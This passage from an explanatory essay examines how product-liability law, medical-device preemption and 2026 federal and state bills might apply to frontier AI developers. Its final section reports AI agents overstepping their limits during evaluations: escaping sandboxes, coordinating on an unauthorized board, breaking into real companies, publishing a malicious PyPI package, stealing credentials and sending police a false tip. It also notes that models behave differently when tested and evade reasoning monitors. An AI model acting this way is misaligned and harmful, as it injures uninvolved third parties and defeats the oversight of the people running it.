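The procedural rules matter as much as the exemption, because DuPont's main problem was the cost of defending lawsuits it won. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a case early, before the patient's lawyers can demand most of its documents. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well.

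Under the Act, a patient also has 90 days after a final judgment against the manufacturer to ask the court to bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. She has to show that the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused her injury and that the other defendants probably can't pay in full. In principle this covers cases where the manufacturer is bankrupt, as Vitek was, but she has to show the negligence from the record of a trial in which she had little access to the supplier's files.

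American implant patenting began to recover around 2000 and returned to its earlier relative level by about 2002. Galasso and Luo don't treat this as proof that the Act worked, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. They cite a 2016 count of only five court cases that tested the Act, and the supplier won all five.

### The component parts rule

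The 1998 Act largely reinforced a protection suppliers already had under state law. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a component seller liable for an injury from the finished product in two cases. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the injury. In the second, the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the injury.

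The reasoning is that a supplier with customers in many industries can't become an expert in every customer's products. The comments to section 5 add that a basic raw material such as sand can't have a defective design, because the mistake is choosing it for the wrong purpose. Teflon, for example, was suitable for frying pans but not for jaw implants.

No court appears to have settled how this rule applies to a frontier model inside another company's app, and a court would first have to treat the model as a product. If it did, liability for an injury, such as one caused by an app that recommends drug doses, would depend largely on where the error came from.

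| What went wrong | Likely position of the frontier developer |
|---|---|
| The model confuses two drugs in any app, and a feasible change to its training would have prevented this | Liable for a defective component |
| The app gave the model an out-of-date medication list | Not liable |
| The app company chose a small, cheap model despite clear documentation that it was unreliable on doses | Probably not liable |
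| The developer's engineers helped design the dosing feature, and the design was unsafe | Possibly liable for substantial participation |

An expert could help distinguish the first two rows by asking the model the same question without the app's instructions and data. If the model still gives the dangerous answer, the fault is probably in the model; otherwise, the app is the more likely cause. The test won't settle every case, because a model might fail only when an app's instructions are long or badly written, and a developer should expect some customers to write bad instructions.

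Developers train their models to answer medical questions and test how well the models do so, which weakens the comparison they will make between a model and sand, a material with countless uses. A developer that advertises its model's scores on medical exams will struggle to argue that medicine was an unforeseen use.

### When does help become participation?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. If an app company does this itself with the developer's standard tools, the developer probably hasn't participated in the app's design. Under the comments to section 5, technical advice about a component does not count as participation by itself. The risk of liability rises when the developer designs a version of the model specifically for the app, or helps redesign the app around the model. A developer whose engineers work inside a hospital company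 for months, choosing the training examples and deciding when the model should refuse, could easily count as participating in the design.

This gives a developer a reason not to help the app company make its product safer. Suppose the app causes $6 million of expected harm, and the developer could reduce that to $5 million by spending $200,000 on helping. If the developer doesn't help, it pays nothing. If it helps, and a court would hold it responsible for 40% of the remaining harm, it takes on $2 million of expected damages. It will help only if the app company pays it at least $2.2 million, which a start-up may not have. The rule makes sense for a plastics company that has no useful knowledge of jaws, but it is more harmful when the supplier understands the component's failures better than anyone else does.

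### What contracts can and can't shift

Developers use their terms to shift responsibility towards deployers and professionals. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from providing tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required deployers to have a qualified professional review such advice before it reached a consumer, and to disclose that they were using AI. These terms create a professional intermediary by contract, which helps the developer argue that a deployer who left out the professional misused the model. That argument is weaker if the developer knew its customers were ignoring the rule and kept selling to them.

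OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 also generally capped each company's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not against claims for injuries to patients. OpenAI's terms required customers to indemnify it for claims arising from their applications. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

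An injured patient hasn't signed the contract between the developer and the app company, so it affects how the companies divide the loss but doesn't limit her claim against the developer. Suppose an app company pays the developer $300,000 a year, the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount, and a patient wins $10 million because of a fault in the model. If she collects from the app company, it can recover at most $300,000 from the developer. If she collects from the developer, the indemnity may entitle the developer to recover the whole $10 million from the app company. But if the app company has only $2 million, the developer is left with $8 million of the loss. If the app company is bankrupt, as Vitek was, the indemnity is worth very little.

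The developer therefore has a reason to check its customers' insurance, as the remaining plastics suppliers did. This could improve safety if insurers charge more for dangerous apps. It could also shut out small companies with safe apps.

People who use a chatbot directly have usually accepted its terms, which typically disclaim responsibility for its answers. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a disclaimer doesn't defeat a valid product liability claim for physical injury. Disclaimers are more effective against claims for financial loss, which product liability law rarely covers. If a law firm compensates a client for a model's bad advice, how much the firm can recover depends mostly on its contract with the software vendor, whose own recovery depends on its contract with the developer. In legal work, the developer's share of liability will probably depend more on contract terms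 than on tort law.

### How far is a model like Teflon?

In the cost model, liability encourages safety spending only if the spending makes harm less likely. DuPont could do almost nothing to make Teflon safer in jaw implants, so a higher liability share *s* raised its costs without encouraging it to spend more on safety. It could refuse to sell, but it knew too little about its customers' products to cut off only the makers of dangerous ones, so makers of good implants lost their supply too.

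A frontier developer can do much more. It can train its model on drug doses, test it, and correct it after release, and one improvement can benefit every app that uses the model. In the earlier example, testing paid for itself under strict liability only if *s* was above 0.5. If ten similar apps use the model and all benefit from the same testing, that testing prevents ten times as much harm and pays for itself once *s* is above 0.05. Serving many markets can therefore make a developer more willing to pay for safety, although it made DuPont more willing to abandon a single market.

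CT scanners are a better precedent here than Teflon. After a series of accidents in which patients received too much radiation, manufacturers introduced scanners that could cut the dose by as much as 80–90%. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, note that hospitals had caused most of the accidents by setting up the machines wrongly. Manufacturers could still redesign the scanners to make those mistakes less dangerous. Press coverage and demand from hospitals also pushed them to do so, so liability was only part of the reason.

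Developers could still leave risky markets. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when they are large and serve many markets, when their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and when they can't easily agree with those customers on who should bear the risk. They name AI as a natural setting for the problem, and a large developer selling to medical start-ups fits this description. Medicine and law probably make up a much larger share of such a developer's business than implants did of DuPont's, so leaving them would cost it more, but it could easily drop a small specialty such as dosing for newborns.

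Leaving the medical market would also work differently for an AI developer. DuPont could stop selling Teflon for implants, and then no new implant would contain it. A developer that bans medical apps but keeps its consumer chatbot will still get medical questions, now from patients with no doctor checking the answers. To leave completely, it would have to train the chatbot to refuse those questions.

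The comparison with Teflon is stronger for developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. These developers can still make a model safer before release, but afterwards they can't correct or monitor the copies, or cut off a reckless customer.

The case for protecting suppliers is strongest for chip makers. A chip maker can't make a model's medical advice more accurate, and it earns very little from any one medical app. The component parts rule should protect it, as it protected DuPont, but plaintiffs might still sue the chip maker if the developer and the app company both went bankrupt, because it might be the only defendant left with money. An early-dismissal procedure like the one in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 would then save it years of legal costs without removing anyone's reason to make the model safer.

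## Could testing or approval of AI models become a similar bar to lawsuits?

Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits without requiring any review of the materials. Device makers with premarket approval (PMA) are protected because the FDA has reviewed the device. No federal law gives AI developers either kind of protection. Politicians argued about "preemption" of AI law throughout 2026, but mostly over whether states may pass their own AI statutes, not whether injured people may sue.

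### Three kinds of preemption

In AI policy, the word covers three different changes to the law:

- Overriding state AI statutes. A state could no longer make developers publish safety plans, for example, but an injured patient could still sue.
- Barring injury claims in general. The RISE Act would do this wherever a professional used the model, even if no regulator had reviewed it.
- Barring injury claims only over models that have passed a federal review, as PMA does for devices.

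Overriding state statutes barely changes a developer's liability share, though victims could no longer cite the violation of a state safety statute as evidence of negligence. A general bar to lawsuits can cut that share to almost nothing while requiring little of the developer. A bar that depends on a review can cut it just as far, but the developer must first pass the review, so safety depends on what the reviewer requires.

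### The White House framework

The Trump administration's effort to override state AI law began with state statutes. In December 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override statutes like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out on November 29 that none of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

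On March 20, 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that states could still enforce those laws against developers. Negligence and product liability law apply to every industry, so most injury claims would probably survive. The framework contains little else on liability apart from advice to avoid rules that lead to excessive litigation.

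One recommendation would block some injury claims by barring states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. Cooper and colleagues compare this to the 2005 law that protects gun makers and to Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The recommendation would most clearly apply to the suit over the Florida State University shooting, because the gunman committed a crime. The family of the woman with epilepsy could still sue, since no third party is alleged to have broken the law. It is less clear whether a patient could sue the developer if a doctor used its model carelessly. Malpractice is a civil wrong and not usually a crime, but a developer could argue that it makes the doctor's use "unlawful". If courts agreed, the recommendation would give developers much of the protection that the RISE Act would.

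*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) also points out that the same injury can look like a design failure or like misuse, because a chatbot's answer depends on both its design and what the user types. Tran expects state legislatures to respond with narrow rules, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols. They might avoid broader rules, such as a duty to adapt safeguards as people's habits change, because developers could attack these as liability for users' conduct. That would be a loss, because a narrow rule covers only the failures that lawmakers have already thought of.

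### The House bills

On June 4, 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use or deployment. Ordinary injury law doesn't specifically regulate AI, so the draft would probably not override it. Trahan's office named only statutes as targets, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

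On July 23 the two introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the three-year limit but is narrower. It would bar states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risks.

The bill's section on state laws never mentions injury claims, but its key word, "requirement", is also the key word in the device clause, and *Riegel* held that state injury law imposes requirements. After a catastrophe, a developer accused of hiding its test results could therefore argue that the lawsuit would create a new duty to disclose. A court would probably let the claim proceed, because the bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws and requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence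 developers", and negligence law applies to everyone.

Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence preserving common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, expressly preserves generally applicable law, "including common law", according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* considered the draft unlikely to advance as written.

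The FRONTIER Act would hardly affect medical and legal claims. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. This definition would exclude a model giving wrong doses to thousands of patients, one at a time.

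Trahan has since proposed to weaken the override. Broadband Breakfast reports that the summary Trahan published on November 19 calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the bill does. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills that cleared House committees had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation but notes that the president can veto it.

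### The Senate talks

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes its main terms, based mostly on accounts from Senate aides. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear weapons.

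*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators had published no text of the bill by September 14 and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. It was therefore unknown whether injury claims would survive. The new duty of care could even help victims if a court treated a breach as evidence of negligence or allowed a parallel claim. But if Congress let only the government enforce the duty, victims might be in the same position as the patients who accused Medtronic of reporting injuries late.

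| Proposal | State law it would override | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws regulating AI development | Mostly kept, but barred over third parties' unlawful use |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Probably kept |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Not expressly kept, but would probably survive against developers |
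| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain catastrophic risks | Unknown |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, 2026 draft | Laws on managing catastrophic risk | Expressly kept |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Any law that conflicts with its immunity | Mostly barred for professional uses |

None of these proposals is known to make protection from injury claims depend on passing a federal review. Some politicians instead want to make it easier to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would do this.

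### State bills that offer a defence

The closest equivalent to PMA protection for AI models has come from the states. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a legal defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

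An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would have required much less. It would have shielded developers from liability for certain very large harms if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would not have required anyone to check whether the safety measures in the reports were adequate. Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier safety statute.

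Since January 2026, a company accused of breaking Texas's AI statute has been able to defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But only the attorney general can sue under that statute, so the defence doesn't affect a patient's injury claim.

### Which reviews deserve deference?

In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court gave PMA devices the protection it had refused to 510(k) devices in *Lohr*, because the FDA had examined the safety of the particular device and the maker then had to build it almost exactly as approved. Most reviews of AI models meet neither condition.

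| Kind of review | Examines one specific model? | Outsider decides if it is safe enough? | Fixes the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own published safety framework | No | No | No |
| Independent assessment under the FRONTIER Act | Not mainly | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No |
| Voluntary government test | Yes | No | No |
| Government power to suspend a dangerous model | Only if the government investigates it | Only if it acts | No |
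| Binding decision before release | Yes | Yes | Only if the law requires it |

A published framework is a company's plan for managing risk. It can be useful evidence in court, especially against a developer that ignored its own plan, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer does enough to make the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks, a test similar to the FDA's for premarket approval (PMA). But the verifier would mainly assess the developer's framework, management and monitoring, and a developer with good safety practices could still release an unsafe model.

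The bill gives immunity to the verifiers instead of the developers. Victims of a catastrophe could win a lawsuit against a verifier only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. The government must revoke the licence if models the verifier verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

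Voluntary tests examine a specific model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. But a developer can decline a review, and a test for one risk provides little evidence about another. For example, a finding that a model is bad at hacking would not help a jury decide whether the drug doses it recommends are safe.

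A power to block dangerous models has different legal consequences from an approval system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. But a model wouldn't have passed a review just because the secretary hadn't suspended it. The Senate bill could come closer to PMA if it required the government to examine every advanced model and decide whether to allow its release.

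### The problem of updates

Even a binding decision would cover only the model that the government examined. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier's report at least every six months, so a developer that releases a new version every two months could release three versions between reports. The bill partly deals with this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if a verifier decides that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

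Freezing approved models would make their approval more like PMA, but it would also delay safety fixes. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for specified future changes to a device, so that the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. A reviewer of AI models could similarly allow new filters and corrections to dosing answers without a new review, but require one when a model gains a capability such as ordering prescriptions by itself.

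A developer that can update its model without new approval has a weaker claim to protection than Medtronic had in *Riegel*. Medtronic could not have redesigned its catheter to satisfy a New York jury without new FDA approval. Such a developer can often start blocking a dangerous answer within days of learning about it.

A model that behaves well in the reviewer's tests may still behave badly in an app that uses a hospital company's instructions and data. Approval of the model alone should not protect the app company from lawsuits, or the developer when its engineers helped design the app.

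### What can present tests certify?

Tests can measure how often a model gives wrong answers to a particular kind of question. Wu and colleagues did this with their medical cases, and a reviewer could set a maximum error rate for a dosing app in the same way. But even if a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, we can only be 95% confident that it gives them less than about once in 1,000. If doctors ask 10 million such questions a year, the model could still give up to about 10,000 dangerous answers.

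This calculation assumes that the test questions are like the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in ordinary use. The second assumption is safe for a pacemaker but increasingly doubtful for frontier models, which can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently in each. That makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in a hospital.

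Evidence about catastrophic risks is weaker still. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

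An approval based on limited capabilities would expire as soon as a more capable model came out. A reviewer also needs more than the published documents, which the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The Act would give verifiers the unredacted records. A court that shielded a developer from lawsuits based only on its published report would not know what the developer had left out.

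### When approval ends liability

How an approval requirement affects safety spending depends on how it compares with what a court would demand. In the worked example, $2 million of testing cuts the medical model's expected harm from $10 million to $6 million, and another $1 million of research cuts it to $4.5 million. Suppose the government must approve the model before release, and approval ends the developer's liability. A lax reviewer asks for only $0.5 million of tests, which cut the expected harm to $9 million.

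| Rule | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, s = 1 | $3 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Strict liability, s = 0.4 | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, s = 1 or 0.4 | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| Lax approval, no liability | $0.5 million | $9 million | $9.5 million |
| Well-set approval, no liability | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
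| Well-set approval plus strict liability, s = 1 | $3 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

Without liability, the developer spends only what the reviewer requires, which does serious damage if the requirement is lax. If the reviewer requires the full $2 million of testing and enforces the rule, the result is as good as under negligence, probably with lower legal costs, and better than under strict liability at s = 0.4. The main loss is the research, because a developer has a financial reason to do it only if it still expects to pay for most of the harm.

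The last row shows that the government can require the testing without ending liability. The case for offering a legal defence as a reward is stronger when approval is voluntary, as certification was in SB 813. At s = 0.4 under strict liability, a developer without a certificate would do no testing and expect to pay $4 million in damages, so it would spend $2 million on a certificate that removed them. Below s = 0.2, its expected damages are less than $2 million, so it wouldn't buy the certificate.

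A voluntary defence of this kind works much like negligence, except that the certifier decides in advance what counts as enough care. The choice of certifier is therefore very important. If one private certifier requires $2 million of testing and its competitor requires $0.5 million, the developer saves $1.5 million by choosing the competitor, and the stricter certifier loses its customers. The government would have to watch the certifiers closely to stop them from competing by requiring less testing.

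### The case for certainty

A developer without an approval defence has to guess what juries will think years later, instead of knowing before release what it has to do, and it may hold back a useful model. Suppose the medical model would prevent $20 million of injuries that doctors would otherwise cause, but the developer would make only $5 million from it before paying for safety and damages. Under strict liability, those two expenses come to at least $7.5 million, so it doesn't release the model. With the well-set approval, it spends $2 million and releases the model. Patients then suffer $6 million of harm from the model but avoid the $20 million of injuries from doctors.

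This is a strong argument against pure strict liability, but American courts seldom apply that rule to product designs. Under a negligence rule that works well, the developer also spends $2 million and releases the model. Approval then only makes the developer surer of the result, which has some value because courts have decided so few AI cases.

Supporters of preemption also want one national standard. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes President Trump's demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A developer sells much the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. Juries might also conflict, with one blaming a developer because its model answered a dosing question and another blaming it because the model refused to answer the same question.

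The argument for overriding state law is stronger for statutes than for injury claims. Fifty different reporting rules impose costs even if nobody gets hurt, while a developer pays damages only after an injury and can then decide how to prevent the next one. Car makers follow national safety standards and still face injury suits in every state. The federal car safety statute expressly provides that meeting its standards doesn't exempt a maker from common-law liability, although the Supreme Court has blocked some claims that conflicted with a particular standard.

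### The case for keeping injury claims

An AI developer will usually learn of new dangers before the reviewer does, as with the Sprint Fidelis heart lead. If approval ends the developer's liability, the developer loses much of its financial reason to look for those dangers. Frontier models are also less well understood than heart leads were.

A review of catastrophic risks also leaves out most of the injuries that patients and clients are likely to suffer. If Congress let such a review bar every claim over the model, a developer that passed a test on biological weapons would also be protected from lawsuits over the drug doses its model recommends. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He was commenting on state statutes, but the same test is sensible for injury claims.

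### Conditions for an approval defence

An approval defence would be reasonable if the law met these conditions:

1. The reviewer examined the model, in the kind of app that caused the injury, for the risk that caused it.
2. The reviewer could refuse approval and did not depend on the developer for business.
3. The required precautions were at least as demanding as those a well-informed court would expect, and the reviewer raised them as safety methods improved.
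4. The developer gave the reviewer everything it knew, and kept reporting incidents after release.
5. The defence ended when the developer changed the model substantially, or when it learned of a serious danger and failed to act promptly.
6. Injured people could see the requirements, so that they could sue a developer that broke them.

The sixth condition would avoid the problem in the Sprint Fidelis case, where patients had to identify a broken requirement in files they could not read in full. The fifth would keep the developer's incentive to look after its product, but to guard against deliberate ignorance, a developer should also lose the defence for dangers that a reasonable search of its own records would have revealed.

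Even then, a presumption of reasonable care would usually be better than a complete bar, because a patient could overcome the presumption with strong evidence that the reviewer had missed something. New Jersey gives a similar presumption to drug makers that follow the FDA's advertising rules.

A narrow product could meet these conditions fairly soon. For an app that suggests antibiotic doses, a reviewer can run thousands of realistic test cases, check the app's records every month, and withdraw approval if errors increase. A general-purpose model can't yet meet the first condition for most of its uses, because nobody can list all the ways people will use it, let alone test them.

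## Which harms from frontier AI lie outside the device record?

Medical devices usually injure the patients who received them, one at a time, after a doctor chose the device. Those patients can normally find out who made it, and the maker can normally pay. Frontier AI can also injure people who never used it, act without a professional checking each step, do more damage than any company could pay for, and leave victims unable to tell which model was responsible. For these harms, a developer's liability share can fall close to zero even if no law protects the developer.

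### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

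The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three break-ins. In each test, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking into a fictional target. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

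- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning recognized that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
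- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

None of these victims had chosen to use the model, so a warning to users would not have protected them, and they were not customers who could switch to another developer. Strict product liability also fits badly, because it applies to sellers and a developer running a test hasn't sold anything. The victims would probably have to sue for negligence.

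A hacked company would have good evidence, because Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped. But the company may lose only the money it spends on investigation and repairs, and courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Even when courts allow a claim, the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

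### Months before the victims knew

A patient usually notices that she is ill, even if she doesn't suspect the device, but an organization may not notice a break-in. Of the three organizations in the July report, the two that Anthropic reached first had not detected theirs. If Anthropic had stayed silent, its liability share for these incidents might well have been zero.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

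Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases, some involving US government websites. Models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police received the tip on July 18 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*), and Anthropic told them about it on October 7 (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*).

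| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins reported in July | Earliest in April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | More than two months later | October 7 |

FDA regulations give device makers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, so the FDA doesn't depend entirely on the makers.

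A 30-day deadline would not have made Anthropic report the July break-ins any sooner. The device deadline starts when the maker becomes aware of the problem, and Anthropic began notifying the victims three days after it found the break-ins. Almost all of the delay came before the discovery, when the evidence was in Anthropic's records but no one had read it. A reporting rule for AI would therefore also need to require developers to search for incidents, because a developer that searches less would have fewer to report.

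Searching is difficult even for a willing developer. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

California's frontier safety statute gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so break-ins that harm only computer systems would apparently not qualify as a loss of control. A bipartisan House bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model and its records for investigators, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

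The White House has so far relied on a warning. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and said delays "will not be tolerated" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A company that ignores the warning may anger the administration, but the warning alone gives victims no new right to sue.

### When nobody can tell which model did it

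Hospital records normally identify a patient's implant and its maker, but a hacked company may see only that an intruder got in. If the attacker used an agent, the agent could have combined models from several developers, and the company that ran the agent could have deleted the logs. If the agent used a model with published weights, the model's developer never had logs of that copy.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters often couldn't find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court let them sue several makers together and collect from each according to its share of the market.

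Market-share liability made sense for DES because every maker sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ, so a developer with an unusually safe model would pay for its rivals' failures. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the market, and one of them prevents $10 million of harm from its own model. Total liability falls by $10 million, but that developer's payments fall by only $2 million, so its effective liability share is 0.2. That still gives it more incentive to prevent harm than if courts dismissed every case without an identified model, since it would then pay nothing in those cases. Preserved records would strengthen the incentive further, because a court could then hold the developer whose model caused the harm liable.

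### Agents with no professional in between

When a doctor follows a model's bad advice, the patient can ask whether the doctor was careless. An agent may take thousands of steps that nobody checks, so there may be no careless doctor to pay for any of the harm it causes. A careful developer doesn't pay under negligence for the harm that remains after testing, which was $6 million in expectation in the worked example.

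Employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would hold companies that use AI agents liable in the same way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and that an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. To apply the rule to an agent, a court would have to pretend that it was a person. Otherwise, the victim must show that the developer or the deployer was careless.

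Criminal law has a similar gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports.

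Paul Ohm of Georgetown is more optimistic about existing injury law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Ohm's September 30 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Ohm argued that judges can adapt old liability principles to new situations, and that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could apply to AI agents. But Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

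Anthropic's changing explanation of the break-ins by its models shows where negligence law would and wouldn't work. In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had misread strong evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single cause in their training.

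Leaving the connection open looks careless on either account, so Weil's gap probably doesn't cover these cases. But if an agent that was supposed to have internet access behaved just as recklessly, the victim would have no obvious mistake to point to.

She might argue that better training would have prevented the harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that training can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone could have achieved the improvement before Mythos 5 was in use. A developer that met the later standard would still expose strangers to a substantial risk, and negligence law might not make it pay for any resulting harm.

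### Existing law or new rules?

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He has also said that the government won't act as a "liability shield" for the companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules.

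This position has some merit, because lawsuits don't require officials to know in advance how to make a model safe, and a developer that pays for harm has a reason to use what it knows to prevent it. But the argument depends on victims noticing the harm, tracing it to the developer and proving carelessness. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's own framework from March, which would bar states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models.

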